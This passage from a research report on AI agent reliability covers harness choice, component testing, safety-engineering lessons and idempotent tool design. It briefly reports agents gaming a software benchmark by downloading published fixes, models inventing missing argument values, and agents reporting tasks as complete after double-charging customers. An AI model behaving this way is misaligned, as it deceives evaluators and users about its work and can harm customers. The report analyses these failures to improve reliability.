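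The two tests used different models and tasks, and multiplication alone could explain much of the difference. Six calls in a row, each with a 91.3% chance of being right, would all be right 58% of the time. Comparing the same models on both kinds of work gives better evidence. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, cites the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, where the leading models select single functions well but do substantially worse when they have to keep track of a situation over several turns or decide whether to call a tool. Tests of single calls don't exercise those skills, so a high score on such tests can't show that a model has them.

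Agents also meet individual requirements much more often than they meet all of them together. In TravelPlanner, a 2024 test, GPT-4 had to plan trips under many constraints. It met individual constraints fairly often but produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time. Later systems reached about 65% by using programs that formally check plans. *FACET* (2026) reports that agents working in a computer's command line passed 89.40% of the individual checks but only 20.94% of the whole tasks, and that many of the failed attempts came close to passing.

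An agent can also understand what to do and then not do it. *OptionWorld* (2026) tests long-term personal assistants. Grok made a timely and well-founded judgement on 50.2% of the targets, but it acted on only 28.0% and succeeded on 23.6%. It therefore failed on more than half of the targets it had judged correctly, and a test of judgement alone would have missed those failures.

*Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compares parts and wholes more directly. The researchers tested seven models on 57 tasks in computational imaging, which reconstructs a picture from indirect measurements, as an MRI scanner does. In one test, each model wrote a plan, which experts judged. In a second, it received a correct plan and wrote the program's individual functions. In a third, it did the whole task from the description and the data.

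Multiplication worked well for the function tests. Claude Opus 4.6 got all the functions right in 75.4% of the tasks for preparing the data, in 61.4% for modelling the physics, and in 49.1% for reconstructing the image. The product of the three is 22.7%, and the model in fact got every function right in 22.8% of the tasks. But it succeeded on 29.8% of the whole tasks, and the results of the part tests didn't settle which ones:

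| Whole tasks solved by Claude Opus 4.6 | Every function right | Some function wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan right | 5 of 7 | 8 of 22 |
| Plan wrong | 1 of 6 | 3 of 22 |

Claude did best on the seven tasks where it had passed both part tests, but it still failed two of them. Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to joining the functions, which must use consistent variable names and data shapes across several files. Of Claude's 17 successes, 12 came on tasks where it had failed at least one part test.

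The researchers found two main reasons for these unexpected successes. Sometimes a flawed plan was good enough for the data. When reconstructing a video of a black hole, for example, Claude left out the recommended model of motion, but the result passed because the black hole in the test data changed so slowly. In other cases, Claude used error messages from the running program to fix its code. In one X-ray task, its functions had failed the function tests because they used a different mathematical convention and scale from the reference program. When Claude did the whole task, it made the functions consistent with each other, and they worked.

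Functions can therefore work together or clash whether or not they passed their separate tests. However, seven tasks are too few to give a precise success rate. Claude also wrote new code for the whole tasks, so it could have got a function right in one test and wrong in another.

### Accidents without a broken part

Safety engineers studied this problem long before there were agents built from language models. Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) distinguishes accidents caused by a failed component from "system accidents", which arise from how components interact. It gives the losses of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander as examples of system accidents. The components of both met their specifications, but the overall design was wrong.

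The lander probably crashed because its software treated a jolt from the legs unfolding during the descent as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The landing sensors detected a real movement, and the software followed its instructions, but the designers had not allowed for the effect of that sensor signal on the software.

The sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term "system accident" after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are so tightly linked that a disturbance spreads quickly. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) consider this too pessimistic, because designers can simplify a system and loosen the links between its parts. They also point out that Perrow concentrated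 on combinations of failures, whereas an accident can also happen when every component is working.

Leveson's argument is about safety, which is different from reliability. An agent that stops and asks for help whenever it is unsure may be safe and still fail to complete many tasks. But the reasoning about components also applies to reliability, because a wrong batch answer, like a lost spacecraft, can come from parts that each did what their designers intended.

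### When a better part makes a worse system

If parts depend on each other, improving one can make the whole system worse. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with a program that captioned photographs. Its first component listed words for the things in the picture. A second wrote 500 possible captions from those words without access to the picture, and a third chose the best caption. The researchers paid people to correct one component's output, ran the rest of the program on the corrected version, and had people judge the captions.

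One photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the first component wrongly included the word "computer". When people removed the word, the caption got worse. Because of its training, the second component gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it described a person instead.

Across 1,000 photographs, correcting the listed activities changed the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. That drop is too small to distinguish from chance, but it shows that even human corrections to one component can fail to improve the captions overall. Correcting the objects raised the share to 69.1%, and correcting all three components raised it to 86.9%.

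Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, found clearer examples in software for self-driving cars. They call an improvement self-defeating if it makes a later component worse even after engineers retrain that component to work with it. Their system estimated distances from a pair of camera images and passed the estimates to a program that detected cars. A new distance estimator cut the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but the score for detecting cars fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The new estimator was more accurate for nearby objects but less accurate for distant ones, and most of the cars were far away.

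One pedestrian detector's score fell further, from 34.42 to 27.64, although the test counted only people within 20 metres. Its training examples included people farther away, whose positions had become less accurate. When the researchers trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the better estimator raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20. Wu and colleagues also describe how two components' errors can cancel out, so correcting one exposes the other. But they acknowledge that improving one component often helps the others.

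In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), too, every research agent was more accurate with a stronger retriever than with a simple keyword search. But better retrieval does not always make the final answer more accurate. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), two agents received a misleading hint with each of 100 questions. When each search returned 20 documents instead of five, the searches found 8.6 percentage points more of the documents that contained the answer, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than five points either way. The agents were no more likely to open those documents, so most of the extra retrieval was probably wasted.

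The fit between a retriever and its agent can matter more than the retriever's size. *AgentIR* (2026) trained a retriever to use the agent's written reasoning as well as its search query. With this retriever, a research agent answered 66.27% of questions correctly, about 15 percentage points more than with a general-purpose retriever twice as large.

Changes that are harmless one at a time can do damage together. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that detects fake medical images and proposes improvements to itself. In one run, it adopted seven changes in a single round, each of which had passed as safe. It had previously been better at recognising fakes than real images, but it then recognised 94% of the real images and only 72% of the fakes. It did not recover in the next ten rounds.

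Testing an agent's mechanisms by removing them one at a time can make them seem useless even when they help in combination. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) tested an agent that operates Android phones. Dividing the work among several agents had a large effect, but removing any other mechanism by itself made no significant difference. Together, those other mechanisms added 11.7 percentage points to the success rate of a single agent. With only 90 tasks and two runs, the experiment may have missed small individual effects.

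None of these experiments exactly repeats Wu and colleagues' finding by showing that a language-model agent gets clearly worse when one component does better on its own test. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), adding a module that tries several solutions lowered a software-engineering score from 73.0% to 71.4% and raised a computer-use score by 2.8 points, but these changes were small, and the module was a new component rather than an improved one. So far, there is stronger evidence that improving a component can fail to improve the agent than that it often makes the agent worse.

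### Is the model just one more faulty part?

An obvious objection is that the welding agents did have a faulty part, the language model, since the tools were right. A developer could measure the model's accuracy like that of any other component and include it in the calculation.

The model did make the mistakes, and three of the six models made none on the original batch questions, so a developer could have removed those failures by choosing a different model. But it is not clear which accuracy the developer should use to calculate the failure rate. GPT-4.1 answered 81 of 81 questions about single cycles correctly. On batches, it answered 25 of 60 correctly with the default setting and 60 of 60 with one call per turn. The single-cycle test is the usual kind of component test, and it predicts no failures. The batch scores differ because of a setting in the harness, so neither is a fixed property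 of the model. To get a figure that predicts the failure rate, the developer has to run an end-to-end test, with whole questions and the same tools and settings that the model will use in practice.

The objection also doesn't cover failures in which the orchestrating model played no part. Both retrieval incidents began when somebody rebuilt an index. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) traced failures in multi-agent systems and attributed 18–29% of them to the agents that plan or direct the work. Even perfect orchestration would leave many of the other failures.

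Leveson adds that the choice of a culprit is partly arbitrary. In 1995, an American Airlines plane crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The approach chart used "R" for Rozo, but the computer used it for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards the mountains. An investigator could blame the mismatched codes, the pilot for not checking the course, or the airline for not warning its pilots about duplicate codes. Each explanation fits the events, and Leveson argues that preventing another accident requires considering them all.

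The welding failures also have several explanations. GPT-4.1 did not keep track of which cycle it had loaded, the tools stored only one cycle at a time, and the harness let the model load eight before reading any. A developer who recorded only "model error" might pay for a more capable model, even though changing one setting was enough to get all 60 answers right.

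## How much does the software around the model matter?

In the welding test, changing one harness setting removed all of GPT-4.1's errors on batch questions. Two harnesses usually differ in many settings, including the instructions they give the model, how much of the history they keep, how they report errors and when they stop. Researchers measure the combined effect with a harness swap, in which the same model attempts the same tasks in two harnesses. Some swaps have changed success rates by more than 30 percentage points, while others have changed them no more than rerunning the same agent.

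### Gaps of 34 points

The best-known large gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents hosted at Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine sets of tasks. On two of the sets, it compares a harness built for that kind of work with a generalist harness that used the same tools and instructions for every task. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, where agents fix 50 real problems in open-source software, the specialised harness, SWE-Agent, scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, the specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12.

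*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the leaderboard to show how much scores differ between harnesses. On the 50 software tasks, switching from SWE-Agent to the generalist harness lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 68% to 34%, GPT-5's from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's by nearly 48 points. The 2025 paper's nine models don't include Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its figures probably come from a later update of the leaderboard. Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run for most of their scores.

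Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment with three models, three harnesses and 100 software tasks. The bare harness did not shorten the history, retry failed calls or check anything. The improved harness compressed the history, used shorter tool descriptions and retried failed calls. The full harness added checks on every step, a detector for repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state. The table shows average success rates over two runs.

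| Model | Bare harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

In one paper, switching from a bare to a full harness (the software around the model) added 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness never made a difference of more than 5 points. The paper calculates that the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. It argues that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model.

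The design of the experiment favours this result. The researchers chose three models because they had similar scores on a public leaderboard, so changing the model could not make much difference. The bare harness lacked features that most products have, which left room for a large difference between harnesses. Zhang and colleagues restrict their argument to models of similar ability and don't claim that the ratio of 7.8 holds elsewhere. They also report that two models swapped places in six of nine comparisons between harnesses, but three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt in 200.

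### Swapping the harness or running it again

An agent's score varies from run to run, so a gap between two harnesses may be partly chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a study in which ten runs of one unchanged agent differed by up to 6 points. To find out how much of a harness gap exceeds this variation, they compared harness swaps with reruns of the same model on the same tasks in the same harness.

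The study tested seven models in three harnesses that programmers use. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with many tools, long instructions and automatic summaries of the session history. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a command line and little else. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest, and four also attempted a larger set of 447, of which 445 could be graded. The agents had no internet access, because in early runs DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts.

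Liu and Han counted how many tasks passed in one run and failed in another. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% (the median over pairs of runs). Swapping the harness, the software around the model, also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. The agents edited much the same files after a harness swap as after a rerun.

If one harness is better at certain tasks, it should win those tasks again when both harnesses are rerun. The researchers checked this with two Qwen models. In 12 cases, two harnesses got different results on a task in both runs. The same harness won both times in five of those cases, which is about what chance would produce. When the researchers compared the two models in the same way, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases.

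Differences in success rates were mostly small too. On the larger set, the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. The average success rates of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends the model about twenty times as much text in instructions and tool descriptions.

A single run can mislead researchers about whether the harness matters. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Across both runs, the gap shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

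Harnesses may still differ in quality despite these results. With 45 tasks, the test would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time, and with 445 tasks it can miss differences below about 5 points. The test did find two larger differences, both involving OpenCode.

With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. The likely cause is the limit on the length of a single model response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode does not do this, and 34 of its attempts ended with a cut-off response; 33 of those attempts failed. The researchers reran 73 tasks on which OpenCode had hit the limit, using a higher limit. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though the increase could be chance. Over the full set of 445 tasks, it would add only about 1.5 points, so the cut-off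 responses may explain only part of the gap.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode solved 27 in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, a gap of 14 percentage points. This was the largest of 21 differences between harnesses on those tasks, and the largest of many noisy measurements is usually an overestimate. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with the same model.

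The harnesses differed more clearly in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hardest tasks, Claude Code solved 41 of 90 and OpenCode solved 36, but the cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. A harness that sends less text is not always cheaper. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three harnesses.

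### Why some gaps are so much larger

Chance can't explain the gaps on the leaderboard. If a rerun changes the outcome of 13% of tasks, it changes six or seven out of 50, and many of those changes cancel out. A gap of 34 points means one harness solved 17 more tasks than the other.

Part of a large gap between harnesses' scores can come from the adapter, the code that connects a harness to a test. Liu and Han cite a comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which five harnesses running the same model spanned 27.4 points. One of them scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Most of its failures with the minimal adapter came from the way the testers had connected it, so the lower score alone would make the harness look worse than it was.

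The leaderboard compared a specialised harness with a generalist one, while all three of Liu and Han's harnesses were built for programming. Harnesses built for the same job will probably differ less than a specialised harness and a generalist one.

Some tasks also depend much more on the harness than others. In *When Agents Fail*, the study that measured wrong results and abnormal endings separately, Zhang and colleagues ran four models in four harnesses and repeated every task four times. On VitaBench, a set of 400 tasks with online services, MiniMax M3's average score ranged from 45% to 51% depending on the harness. On LOCA-Bench, which has 75 tasks with very long inputs and requires an exact final result, the same model scored 13% in the Pi harness and 87% in Codex CLI. The other three models also did best on LOCA-Bench with Codex CLI.

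A harness's handling of long histories could produce such a difference. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) built a harness whose mechanisms they could switch off one at a time. One was context management, which summarises older steps so that the history still fits into the model's input. They tested it with a deliberately low input limit. On web browser tasks, switching it off cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate from 44% to 5%, because the history overflowed in 67 of 72 attempts. On calculations from patient records, switching it off made almost no difference. At the models' normal limits, the five publicly released harnesses in the study summarised the history in only 2–5% of attempts.

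An agent that fails a task because its context overflows might have failed it anyway. In Liu and Han's tests, mini-SWE-agent, which has no context management, failed 11 of the 45 hardest tasks because of overflow in one run with Qwen3.8-27B. The other two harnesses also failed most of those 11. Context management therefore helps most on tasks that are long but otherwise within the model's ability.

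Weaker models may also depend more on their harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study, Harness-Bench, that came to this conclusion, and o4-mini, which had the largest gap on the leaderboard, is a small model. But the paper's own results show that a strong model can be just as sensitive to its harness.

### When the best harness depends on the model

Li and colleagues tested five models in four harnesses on three sets of tasks. One set was Terminal-Bench 4, from which they used 63 difficult tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Here are the results for two of the models in two of the harnesses:

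| Model | OpenHands | PI | Change from OpenHands to PI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% | −27.0 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% | +11.1 points |

Claude is the better model in OpenHands, and GPT is the better model in PI. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of the harness depends on the model. Without an interaction, both rows would have the same number in the last column, and a developer could find the better harness for one model and use it with all the others.

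The size of an interaction can be calculated by comparing each score with what the averages predict. Claude averages 43.7% over the two harnesses, PI averages 45.2% over the two models, and the average of all four scores is 49.2%. If the effects of model and harness simply added up, Claude in PI would score

43.7 + 45.2 − 49.2 = 39.7%

Claude in PI scores 30.2%, which is 9.5 points lower than a developer would predict from the averages alone. This difference is the interaction residual.

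Each score in the table comes from one run. Claude solved 17 fewer tasks in PI than in OpenHands, which is unlikely to be chance, but GPT's gain of seven tasks could be partly luck. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues report a similar case, in which they ran each model four times in each harness on 45 software tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 36.1% in Codex CLI and 32.2% in OpenCode, while MiniMax M3 scored 30.6% and 62.8%. DeepSeek's lead in Codex CLI is small, but the change of harness clearly affected the two models differently.

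The records of individual attempts suggest some causes. Li and colleagues found that models usually tried to repair an error once it was visible to them, so much depended on whether the harness reported it. PI sets no time limit on commands, and in 34 attempts on two of the sets, the agent was stuck in a command that never finished and the model received no message about the problem. GPT did well in PI partly because it set its own time limits on most commands. PI also ends an attempt when a response hits the output cap, as OpenCode did with Qwen3.8-27B. The harness openJiuwen instead prompts the model to continue. It did so in 100 attempts, 48 of which earned at least some credit.

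OpenHands has a different weakness. It ends an attempt when the model repeats the same failing action several times. This happened in 55 attempts, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which repeatedly tried to edit a file without supplying the new text. In one task, Kimi had designed a repair to a payment system, but OpenHands stopped it before it had written any code because it sent the same faulty edit four times. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen.

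The same harness can be best for a model across different kinds of work. Kimi K3 had its best score in openJiuwen on all three sets of tasks, by 6 to 11 points. For the other four models, the best harness varied between sets.

A model only sometimes works best in a harness from the company that made it. In Li and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of the three sets, but OpenHands scored 8 points higher on the third, Terminal-Bench 4. OpenAI's Codex was never the best harness for GPT. Liu and Han found no advantage to using Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 on their 45 hardest tasks. The model solved 36, 37 and 36 of them in three runs with Claude Code, compared with 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

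*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared how five models performed in their own companies' harnesses and in a simple shared one. It used 570 cases in which an agent had to gather evidence before acting. For example, an agent asked to refund a duplicate charge had to confirm that this particular charge was a duplicate. Each model ran three times in each harness.

| Model | Own company's harness | Shared harness | Difference (95% interval) |
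|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.6% | 58.4% | +4.2 (−0.7 to +9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.7% | 56.0% | +4.7 (0.0 to +9.5) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.9% | 53.5% | +4.4 (+1.1 to +7.9) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 62.1% | 59.3% | +2.8 (−1.2 to +6.8) |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.6% | 35.4% | −6.8 (−11.2 to −2.5) |

Only DeepSeek clearly did better in its own company's harness, and GLM clearly did worse. The other three differences are positive but could be due to chance.

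Agents with similar totals can also differ in which cases they solve. Lin and colleagues counted a case as solved if at least two of its three attempts succeeded, and found that the two Qwen agents had different results on 134 of the 570 cases. The agent in Qwen's own harness solved 75 of these, and the other agent solved the remaining 59. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since rerunning the same agent would also change some outcomes.

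A new harness can also replace one kind of failure with another. In cases that called for a single action, GLM acted too early 66% of the time and failed to act 1% of the time in its own company's harness, compared with 29% and 37% in the shared harness. The total hardly changed, from 67% to 66%, but a shop would much prefer a delayed refund to one it should never have made.

### Finishing an attempt and solving the task

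A success rate does not show whether an agent did the work badly or never delivered it. *When Agents Fail* therefore introduces a second measure:

valid completion rate = attempts that end normally and leave a result the grader can read ÷ all attempts

The valid completion rate does not measure correctness, so an agent that always stops properly but submits a wrong answer scores 100%.

The two measures together help to locate a problem. MiniMax M3 in Codex CLI averaged 36 points out of 100 on AgentSkillOS, a set of tasks in which agents choose from a library of skills to produce files. Only about a third of its attempts ended validly, but Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that those averaged about 95 points. The developer of such an agent should first find out why the other attempts did not end validly.

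Kimi K2.7 had the opposite problem on ClawMark, a set of office tasks that last several simulated days. In Codex CLI, every attempt ended validly, but the average score was 12. In OpenCode, 88% ended validly and the average was 70. In a third harness, DeepAgents, only 53% ended validly, and the average was still 59.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause of the low scores and found attempts in which the model's reasoning included a next action that the model then didn't take. This happened in 40.5% of attempts in Pi, where Kimi also averaged 12, and never in OpenCode or DeepAgents. But in Pi and Codex CLI, attempts with this fault scored almost the same as those without it, so it can't be the main reason for the low scores.

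*MedicalHarness* also found that harnesses differed more in whether agents delivered an answer than in how good the answers were. Wang and colleagues compared five harnesses on clinical calculations and on questions about long patient histories. With most models, average scores differed by only 2 to 6 points between harnesses on the questions that every harness answered. The share of attempts that produced any answer differed by up to 54 points.

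Zhang and colleagues combined the two measures by counting only the credit that agents earned in valid attempts, then comparing each harness with the best one for the same model. Across three models and six sets of tasks, OpenCode averaged 87% of the best score, and the other three harnesses averaged 64% to 77%. OpenCode still ranked first when the researchers left out any one model or any one set of tasks. A company that needs one harness for several models can therefore find a reasonable default, even if another harness is better for some of them. But the default depends on which harnesses are compared. Liu and Han tested OpenCode against two different competitors and found no overall leader.

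### The same bank rules in five harnesses

The harness can also change how well an agent obeys rules. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) built a simulated bank whose rules paraphrase European law on matters such as consumer credit and money laundering. Four models each handled 156 customer cases in five harnesses. A case counted as correct if the agent did everything the rules required and nothing they forbade.

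In the basic harness, the model called one tool at a time and had the whole rulebook in its input. Three other harnesses each changed one thing. In one, the model could reach the rules only through a search tool; in another, it received a long customer history; and in the third, a second copy of the model reviewed its actions and messages. In the fifth harness, a fixed program looked up the relevant records in advance and the model made a single decision. The average over all four models ranged only from 87.3% with the search tool to 92.1% with the reviewer, but individual models varied more between harnesses.

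| Model | Rules through search | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.7% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 82.1% | 93.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.7% | 92.3% |

Qwen was the best of the four models with the reviewer and the worst with the search tool. A bank that tested the models in only one of these harnesses might choose the wrong model for the other. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores, by contrast, varied by at most 2 points across the five harnesses.

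The order of the models is uncertain because most of their scores are close together. The evidence that a harness's effect depends on the model is also weak. If the harnesses affected all four models equally, chance would still produce differences this uneven about 7% of the time. Huyut calls the result suggestive rather than conclusive. The study covers only models that a bank could run on its own computers, so all four were of moderate size.

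Some failures occurred in every harness. Customers may withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, and the agents had to work out from the dates whether that period had passed. They handled 67% to 71% of the withdrawal cases correctly, whichever harness they used. The reviewer didn't help, probably because it was the same model and made the same mistakes with dates.

### Separating the parts of a harness

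*MedicalHarness* tested five models with five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, running each combination three times. On average, the choice of model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the choice of harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for another 12%, and differences between repeated runs for the remaining 18%.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents* reported that the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. Wang and colleagues calculated the same ratio for their own data and got 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the kind of task. When they kept only three of the five models, the ratio for questions about patient histories rose from 0.64 to 1.45. The ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses researchers choose, so neither study shows whether developers should generally spend money on a better model or a better harness.

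Developers would also like to know which parts of a harness to improve, and whether those improvements add up. To find out, researchers would have to test every combination of overall design, tools and checks, which none of the studies cited here does. Huyut changed access to the rules, memory and review separately. Wang and colleagues switched off context management, planning and direct access to tools one at a time.

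Zhang and colleagues' three harnesses come closest, because they differ in all these respects, but the changes weren't tested separately. The full harness keeps the improved harness's compressed history, shorter tool descriptions and retries, and adds checks. It raised success rates by a further 9 points for GLM, 5 for GPT and 1.5 for Kimi. The experiment can't show how the same checks would have affected the bare harness. They might have helped more there, because there were more errors to catch, or less, because the harness couldn't retry a failed call.

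A complete experiment would be large but feasible. Two versions each of the design, the tools and the checks would make eight harnesses. Testing each harness with two models, three times on each of 445 tasks, would take 21,360 attempts. Kapoor and colleagues made about that many for their whole leaderboard, which cost about $40,000.

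## Which tool designs prevent failures?

A tool can contribute to a failure even if its code is correct, because a call can go wrong before the tool runs, while it runs, or when the model reads the result.

Before the tool runs, the model may choose the wrong tool or none at all. *When Agents Fail to Act* (Huang, Malwe and Wang, 2026) tested older models on 1,980 invoice tasks. The smallest, Qwen2.5 3B, failed to make a valid call to update the database in 881 of the 990 tasks that involved images. The researchers read 200 such failures by small models, and in about 68% of them the model had written an answer without calling the tool. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 32B made no tool errors, so a better model can largely remove this problem.

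The model may also choose the right tool but give it the wrong arguments. Albayaydh and colleagues cite the NoisyToolBench test, in which models that lacked a required value tended to invent a plausible one instead of asking the user. A strict schema, which specifies the type and format of each argument, lets a tool reject a payment with no currency, but not a well-formed payment from the wrong customer. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore separates misuse of the interface from calls that are wrong in meaning.

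The tool's reply can be misleading too. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes services that report success after doing only part of a job, and calls that time out even though the action took effect.

Finally, the model can misread a correct result. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, describes an agent that asks a database how many accounts are linked to a given one. The database returns a first page of 100 rows and reports a total of 343, but an agent that counts the rows will answer 100. Zhang proposes that the database attach a record of what it left out, and that a program check the agent's claims against this record. The program would accept "343" and reject "100". It would not confirm a claim that none of the accounts is in Ohio, because the first page leaves out 243 rows.

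### A payment that times out

Timeouts are especially difficult because an agent can make the right call every time and still do harm. Suppose a shop's agent has to collect a payment:

1. The agent calls the payment tool to charge a customer $60 for order 5502.
2. The payment service charges the card.
3. The service's reply gets lost, and the harness tells the model that the call timed out.
4. The model assumes that the payment failed and makes the same call again.
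5. The service treats this as a new request and charges another $60. This time the reply arrives.
6. The agent reports that the payment succeeded, but the customer has paid $120.

Both calls used the right tool with the right arguments, so a test of single calls would find no error.

An idempotency key prevents a retry from charging the card twice. (An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.) The key is a unique label, such as "charge-order-5502", that the agent attaches to the first request. The service stores the label with the outcome. When a retry arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored outcome instead of charging the card again.

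The agent can also do a read-back check, which means looking up the charges for the order before it retries. If it finds the $60 charge, it stops. But the check fails if the original request is still in progress. The agent then finds no charge and retries, and both requests go through.

Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking can't solve this problem unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. A request that never ran and one that is late look the same until the late one takes effect, so an agent that eventually retries in one case will also retry in the other. If the delay is longer than the agent waits, the customer pays twice.

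Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, work through the possible outcomes of a retry. Extended to include read-back checks, their analysis gives these numbers of charges:

| Agent's response to the timeout | Original never ran | Original still running | Original finished but not yet visible | Original finished and visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
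| Check, then retry if no charge appears | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### How a model can defeat the key

The key works only if the retry carries the same key. Conventional software can save a request and send it again unchanged. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes an incident on 1 May 2026 in which a service started a job as requested, but the sender received an error message and repeated the request, byte for byte, eight seconds later. The developers then made the service store recent requests for 30 seconds and return the earlier response if an identical request arrives.

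When a model retries a request, it writes the request again and may change it. If the harness computes the idempotency key from the whole request, changing the description from "Order 5502" to "Payment for order 5502" produces a different key. The model may also make up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the original. In Li's tests of late requests, agents reused the original key in 432 retries, and none caused a duplicate. Of the 56 retries that followed a request with no key, 68% caused a duplicate. Both retries with a changed key also caused duplicates.

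A model can also pick the wrong key from its input. Liu and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a software task that had timed out, along with the valid key and another key that didn't apply. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the other key a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the label was "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose correctly. All three ran with reasoning switched off, so Luna might do better with it on.

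Li recommends that the harness create one key for each intended action and replace any other key that the model supplies on a retry. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes another option, computing the key from selected fields so that the wording of a description doesn't affect it. The developer has to choose those fields carefully, because if the key depends only on the customer and the amount, the tool will mistake a customer's second $60 order on the same day for a repeat.

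Keys also expire. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that the draft internet standard for idempotency keys lets each service decide how long to keep them. An agent that resumes work the next day may send the right key to a service that has already deleted it.

### How much keys and checks help

Li tested nine models in 25,930 attempts on simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and other work. Li deliberately caused errors, a method called fault injection, so the figures measure how often agents duplicate an action after a particular fault occurs. These faults may be rare in practice.

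The six strongest models usually checked whether an action had taken effect before retrying it. When it had and only the reply was lost, they repeated the action in 0.5% of attempts. When the original request was late, they caused a duplicate in 56% of attempts, and the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 25%. When the network delivered a request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of attempts, because no error message prompted the agents to check. Across all the models, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the attempts that produced a duplicate.

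Li then changed the tools so that every action that needed a key could accept one. Across four models, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Changing the harness had much less effect. With the original tools, three widely used harnesses and a minimal one all had duplicate rates between 26% and 30%.

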